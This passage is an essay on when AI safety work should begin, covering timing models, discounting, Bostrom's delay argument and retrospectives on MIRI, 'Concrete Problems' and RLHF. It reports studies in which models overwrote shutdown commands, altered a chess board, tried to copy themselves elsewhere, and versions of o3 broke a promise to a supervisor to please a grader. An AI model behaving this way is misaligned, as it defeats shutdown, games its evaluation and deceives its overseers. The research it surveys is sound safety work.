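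Shorter forecasts also change which projects make sense. If the technology has the same chance of arriving each year and the median forecast is three years, a 15-year project has only a 3% chance of finishing in time, even if it starts today. A one-year project has a 79% chance if it starts today and a 63% chance if it starts next year. Delay therefore matters most for quick projects, while slow ones are mainly useful if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

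### Discounting a catastrophe

People who accept all these calculations may still give a future disaster less weight than a present one. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an average discount rate of about 33% a year in experiments with individuals, compared with about 5% in models of whole economies. A harm thirty years away keeps 23% of its weight at a 5% rate, but only about 0.02% at 33%.

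Neither rate determines how a government or a laboratory should treat a catastrophe. A death in thirty years is no less bad for the person who dies than a death today. A better reason for discounting is that some other disaster might come first and make the precaution pointless. Cook and Corlouer used 2% a year for risks of this kind, so a harm thirty years away counts 55% as much as the same harm today.

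Growiec and Prettner argue that this reason has an awkward consequence. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and M the yearly chance of human extinction. A selfish person gives a benefit t years away a weight of

(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

Someone who cares equally about all their descendants can ignore m if each generation replaces the last, but not M, because extinction leaves no descendants. If M rises from 1% to 5%, the weight of a benefit thirty years away falls from 74% to 21%. People who think extinction is more likely therefore have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad similarly argues in *High risk, low reward* that pessimism about extinction greatly reduces the value of efforts to prevent it.

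The conclusion depends on what those efforts achieve. If M is 1% every year, humanity can expect to last about 100 more years, and if M is 5%, about 20. Removing one percentage point of risk for a single year adds about a year in the first case and a fifth of a year in the second, as the argument implies. But if safety work could bring M down to 0.1% for good, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years. That would add 900 years in the first case and 980 in the second, so the work would be worth slightly more when the danger was greater. The paradox is strongest for risks that never end and much weaker if most of the danger comes from one transition that people can get through safely.

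People may also have good reason to pay for prevention even if they don't care about future generations. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, by Lashkari, explains a 2025 model by the economist Charles Jones. The amount Americans will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death implies that they value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. No amount of spending is certain to remove the risk from AI, and in the model's main case people should spend about 16% of their income on AI safety. Lashkari praises the attempt but doubts that people can define the risk, or what the money would buy, as clearly as they could for a pandemic.

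### The cost of delaying AI

If safety work starts late, people can delay the technology to make up time. But Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, now argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that many people could die because of long delays. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

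He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would extend life by only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

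The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom often finds a delay worthwhile. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and about 2.5% of people die each year. If another year of safety work would cut the risk to 17%, people should wait, because the lower risk would save more people, on average, than would die during that year. If the work would cut the risk only to 19%, they should launch. In most of his cases, the best delay is less than ten years.

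These results are based only on the interests of people already alive. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and including them could justify a much longer wait, because extinction would prevent all those people from ever living. Even on his assumptions, the argument is against delaying AI, not against starting safety work early. Safety work finished in advance shortens the wait needed later, so fewer people die during it.

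Bostrom expects some of the best safety work to come late. Once researchers have the actual system, they can test it directly and use it to help them, so he thinks progress would be very fast for weeks or months. He therefore often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His view partly supports premise 3 of the case for waiting, that work done now would not carry over, at least for work that needs the finished system. But his plan relies on developers being willing to pause when competition may be fiercest, and he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

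### Measures that can be ready at any time

Google DeepMind has planned for uncertain dates by seeking an "anytime" approach to safety, meaning one that developers could put in place quickly if it became necessary. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that they are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030. They therefore concentrate on methods that fit easily into the way companies already train and run AI, such as monitoring a model's behaviour and restricting what it can access.

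Some approaches to safety might give stronger guarantees than others but not be ready in time. Suppose one project gives complete protection after 15 years, and another gives a 50% chance of protection after one year but never improves. If the technology has a constant yearly chance of arriving, the slow project is better only if the median arrival time is more than 14 years away. At a median of 40 years, the slow project has a 77% chance of protecting people and the quick one 49%. At a median of five years, the chances are about 13% and 44%.

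Shah and colleagues also accept that they must prepare before there is clear evidence that AI has the dangerous abilities, a problem they call an "evidence dilemma". They expect AI to improve without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into it, so they plan for the next few stages and leave new risks from superintelligence for later. They also assume that the dangerous systems will come from roughly today's methods, which is the opposite of premise 2 of the case for waiting. If a very different design overtook those methods, DeepMind might have to replace many of its measures, and the new ones would also take time to develop.

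## Whether early AI safety work proved useful

The most serious argument for putting off AI safety work was that nobody could make a system safe before someone had invented it. Bengio gave this as one of his reasons, and premise 3 of the case for waiting is the same claim, that work done now would not carry over to the dangerous system. Some researchers worked on safety anyway while most experts thought advanced AI was decades away, so we can see what became of their work.

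### Ord's five considerations

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argued that the best time for safety work depends on the kind of work. Only one of his five considerations favours waiting. He called it nearsightedness, meaning that it is hard to see far in advance which work on a risk will prove useful. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

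The other four considerations favour an early start. Course setting means working out whether a group is heading in the right direction and changing course if it isn't. If a movement is training specialists in the wrong subject, it wastes more effort each year until someone notices.

Self-improvement means gaining skills or influence that last and need little upkeep. A researcher who earns a degree early in their career has more years to use it.

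Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent a year can pay for twice as much work in two or three decades. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later work. But he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done one after another. Builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper until they have finished the first. If a research problem has five such steps of three years each, it takes 15 years whether ten researchers work on it or ten thousand. Ord was least sure about this consideration, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

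He guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. On those guesses, an hour of growth or course setting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of specific research. He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He therefore wanted people to concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth for a decade, and then do more specific research.

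But specific research can also help a field grow. Suppose a year of research in 2014 was worth only a tenth of a later year, but the resulting paper persuaded two people to spend a year each on the problem later. The 2014 research would then have been worth 2.1 later years, 2 of them from the people it persuaded. Ord accepted that some early research could be worthwhile for reasons like this, or because it would show whether a risk was credible. One reader replied that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about research.

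The dates were the weakest part of the plan. Anyone who followed it exactly would have left most specific research until 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. They might have had more people to do it by then, but much less time than Ord expected.

### Judging old research in hindsight

The four pieces of early work discussed below are too few to show how early research usually turns out, and people remember them partly because they were influential. Even an idea that later researchers used may have made little difference if someone else would have thought of it in time.

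We cannot know what a larger early effort would have found. Today's AI systems also may not be the most dangerous ones, so an early idea that has applied so far could still fail on later systems.

### Why machines might protect themselves

The idea of instrumental convergence goes back to 2008, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable machines would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Bostrom developed the argument in 2012, and neither version depended on how the machines were built.

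Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something similar in 2021. In their model, most possible goals favour keeping options open. For example, suppose a machine can either shut down or stay on and choose among three other outcomes. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the four outcomes highest, there is a 75% chance that staying on is best. With 99 other outcomes, the chance is 99%. But developers don't choose goals at random, so we can't infer from this how often a real system would resist shutdown.

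Researchers have since looked for this behaviour in real systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", describes an experiment in which researchers told models to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. In another experiment, models playing chess against a powerful program occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially after researchers told them they could not win by normal play.

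Chin (2026) writes in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that some models have tried to copy themselves to other machines. He attributes such behaviour to systems pursuing goals with tools and some awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct. But the experiments put models in adversarial situations, so they are better evidence of what models can do than of what they usually do.

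*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the original theories were also mainly about agents that learn by trial and error to earn rewards. Language models first learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model might therefore resist shutdown because it is imitating a story, and people would credit the theories with a prediction that came true for another reason.

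Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that people have drawn too strong a conclusion from the theory. Even if power is useful for many goals, it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, let alone pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about fairness and other people. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorem shows that AI systems would lack any such restraint.

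Thorstad also asked a language model, GPT-4o, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, as a machine does in one of Russell's examples. GPT-4o answered that it would not and explained why doing so would be wrong. This answer is good evidence that models understand such objections, but weaker evidence that they would act on them when something else earned a higher reward.

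*Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found strong evidence of AI systems exploiting loopholes in their goals but no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking. The review says this is probably because the systems were not yet sophisticated enough. That may be right, but we would also expect no clear cases if the theory that sophisticated systems seek power were wrong.

Omohundro and Bostrom therefore gave later researchers something specific to test for, years before any system could show it, although they did not provide a way to prevent it. This counts against premise 3, at least for identifying dangers.

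### MIRI's mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024), they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to safety in about 2003. This change of direction is a good example of course setting, and it would have been much less useful twenty years later.

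From 2013 the institute concentrated on the mathematics of ideal reasoning and decision-making, which it called agent foundations. In its 2014 research agenda, the institute asked, for example, how a machine should reason about a world that contains the machine itself, and how a machine could assign probabilities to mathematical statements it had not yet proved. It also asked how to design a machine that would let people correct it, even if its goal gave it a reason to resist.

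MIRI's questions were meant to apply to any advanced AI, so they would still apply if the dangerous system differed from existing ones, as premise 2 of the case for waiting held. Yet this work has been used the least of the four pieces. Companies built today's language models from large amounts of text and computing power, without needing answers to most of the questions. Because the work avoided assumptions about a system's design, it was harder to apply to any particular system.

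In 2017 the institute changed its main focus to new research that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, who then led it, wrote in December 2020 that this effort had "largely failed". His assessment did not cover the earlier mathematics, which the institute continued to support on a smaller scale. In 2023 it made policy and communications its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

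Critics can take the lack of progress as evidence that the mathematics came too early. MIRI thinks that the problem is extremely hard and that most other safety researchers are avoiding the difficult parts. If so, the work needed more time than almost anyone had allowed for, and people should have started sooner. We can't tell from the lack of progress which explanation is right.

The work may also have lost some of its value because MIRI moved on to other work. According to comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, agent foundations research still had no new institution to support it, and former staff who tried to set up a network had received relatively little funding. Early researchers need an organisation that will last until their results are useful, which fits Ord's view that preventing a group's collapse is valuable early on.

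### Five concrete problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked for problems that researchers could study in existing machine-learning systems and that would become more important as AI improved. They thought talk of superintelligence often led to needless speculation. Announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

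They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes, if it earns rewards for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because nobody has time to check each decision |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
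| Distributional shift | Use office cleaning methods that are dangerous in a factory |

Amodei and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex, because complicated systems have more potential loopholes, which more capable systems are better at finding. They were thinking mostly of robots and game-playing programs, but the same problem has since appeared in language models, which companies now train by rewarding them for completing tasks.

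In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores them. This problem is related to exploiting loopholes, but a model can exploit a loophole without any idea of how its work is scored. Acting on beliefs about the grader is hard to detect because a model that tries to get a high score behaves just like one that tries to help people, as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

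The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. This table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
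|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behavior depended far more on what the grader appeared to want. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, although the trend varied by test. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't show how OpenAI's released model would behave. But they support the 2016 concern that more training could make this kind of problem worse.

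The solutions proposed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* have proved less useful than its warnings. One proposal was to prevent side effects by penalising a machine for changing its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues recognised that a simple version might make a robot resist all change, including changes made by people. Such penalties have not become a standard part of training language models.

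Another proposal was a "trip wire", a loophole that developers deliberately leave open to catch a system exploiting it. The paper warned that a capable system might recognise the trap. Højmark and colleagues found something similar when they gave models a direct choice between the grader's preference and the user's. Some models recognised the test, and one chose the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that. Researchers had identified this weakness ten years earlier and still had no reliable solution, which is a reason to start safety work early.

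### Learning from human preferences

A way to train AI on people's judgements carried over most clearly from the early work. Paul Christiano and his co-authors described it in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They meant it for tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip.

A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and chooses the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is

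e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two attempts have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one a person prefers, and a lead of 2 points raises that chance to about 88%. The main system then trains on scores from the reward model, which can score far more attempts than people have time to watch. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of the system's behaviour. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours and would have cost around $36 at the US minimum wage.

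Christiano has recalled that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on human judgements would be impractical. He and his colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later adapted it to language models. The method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post from the time, describes the company's InstructGPT models as the culmination of papers from 2017, 2019 and 2021. With this training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, performed as well as one with 175 billion. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, and it became standard.

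Premise 3 was therefore false for this method, which carried over from video games to a very different kind of system. Its development was also a small example of serial depth, because each stage needed better models and software than the one before. An early attempt with language models in 2017 was not promising enough to expand, and the first full project took until 2019, about two and a half times as long as Christiano had planned.

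However, the method has not solved the problem Christiano most wanted to solve. People can reward only what looks good to them, so a system may learn to produce work that looks right but isn't. He expected this from the start and hoped to improve the method by using AI to help people judge the work, for instance by having two systems debate each other. He thought such techniques would begin to work on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He has acknowledged that researchers could have waited to do most of that follow-up work.

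He also thinks someone would have developed the basic method later, once companies needed it. If he is right, the early start mainly gave researchers more time to find the method's faults.

### Whether safety research sped up AI

Some critics think early safety work on training models with human feedback did more harm than good. This training let a small InstructGPT model do the job of one more than a hundred times larger, which appealed to companies whether or not they cared about safety. Critics argue that human feedback also made ChatGPT reliable enough to sell, and so helped start a race between OpenAI, Google and others.

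People concerned about safety also helped make language models larger. In a conversation between the founders of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff set up in 2021, one says that using human feedback was "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Smaller models had not been capable enough to learn from it. Another founder recalls that OpenAI's safety team did the scaling work, partly because people would take the team seriously if it could forecast AI progress.

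According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, several of the company's future founders worked out "scaling laws" in 2019. These predict how much a model will improve as developers make it larger and train it on more data. They help with forecasting, but companies can also infer from them that spending more money is likely to produce a better model.

The usual defence of building large language models early is that other companies would soon have built them anyway, so it was better for people who cared about safety to do it first. Critics reply that Google's leaders turned down a proposal to combine the company's resources for one giant model and changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out.

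Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. In later discussion, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while a critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. They also disagreed about whether ChatGPT succeeded because of human feedback or because it was free and easy to use. Christiano conceded that the better argument against safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models at all.

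Suppose a method saves later safety researchers a year of work on one project but brings dangerous AI ten weeks closer. That project still gains almost ten months, but every other safety project loses ten weeks. If the method also started a race that made companies less careful, the total harm could be much greater, and nobody has a good estimate of how much greater.

This criticism is hard to reconcile with a blanket version of premise 3. If early safety work sped up the development of later systems, it carried over to them, even if it helped developers build them more than it helped anyone control them. The criticism also adds to Ord's point about nearsightedness, because researchers who can't foresee how others will use their work may cause harm as well as waste their time.

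### Robin Hanson's objection

In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson gave further reasons for saving resources until there was a concrete design. He said engineers planning a nuclear power station can ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst, but they can't do this with an abstract idea of a power station. Most technologies also go wrong on a small scale first. People can study actual car crashes, for instance, because each one harms relatively few people.

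Hanson agreed that early work would make sense if AI might arrive suddenly and fully formed. If the chance of that were 1 in 200 each year, he thought people should prepare at once. But he thought technology mostly advances through many small improvements, so there would be time to see AI coming. He put human-level AI at least a century away. He also worried that people who heard too many early warnings might ignore a later one that was right.

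The record supports Hanson's view of the value of concrete systems. Of the four pieces of work, MIRI's abstract mathematics was used least, and a method its inventors could test was used most. Although Christiano started early himself, he also expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous. The 2026 experiments on o3 could not have been done in 2016.

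But researchers could begin without the final system. They used Atari games to develop a method that later worked on language models, and an imaginary cleaning robot to explain reward hacking. Hanson made an exception for "actual, concrete problems" that would have covered some of this work, so he and the researchers disagreed less about method than about how soon the problems would matter.

Hanson's forecast is harder to defend. He said people should build a field only when the time needed to build it roughly matches the time until they need it. A student who began a five-year doctorate in AI safety just after the 2019 interview would have finished in 2024, when companies were already competing to build more capable models. By his own rule, 2019 was not too early to start. Yet in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, Hanson still argued for delay in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (Hanson,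 2022).

The record is weaker evidence against his view of how many people should have been working on the problem. He told AI Impacts that 100 people thinking about possible future problems would probably be enough, and that even ten might be. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2017 paper on human preferences had ten authors between them. Turning the 2017 method into a product took much larger teams, but by then companies had their own reasons to pay for the work.
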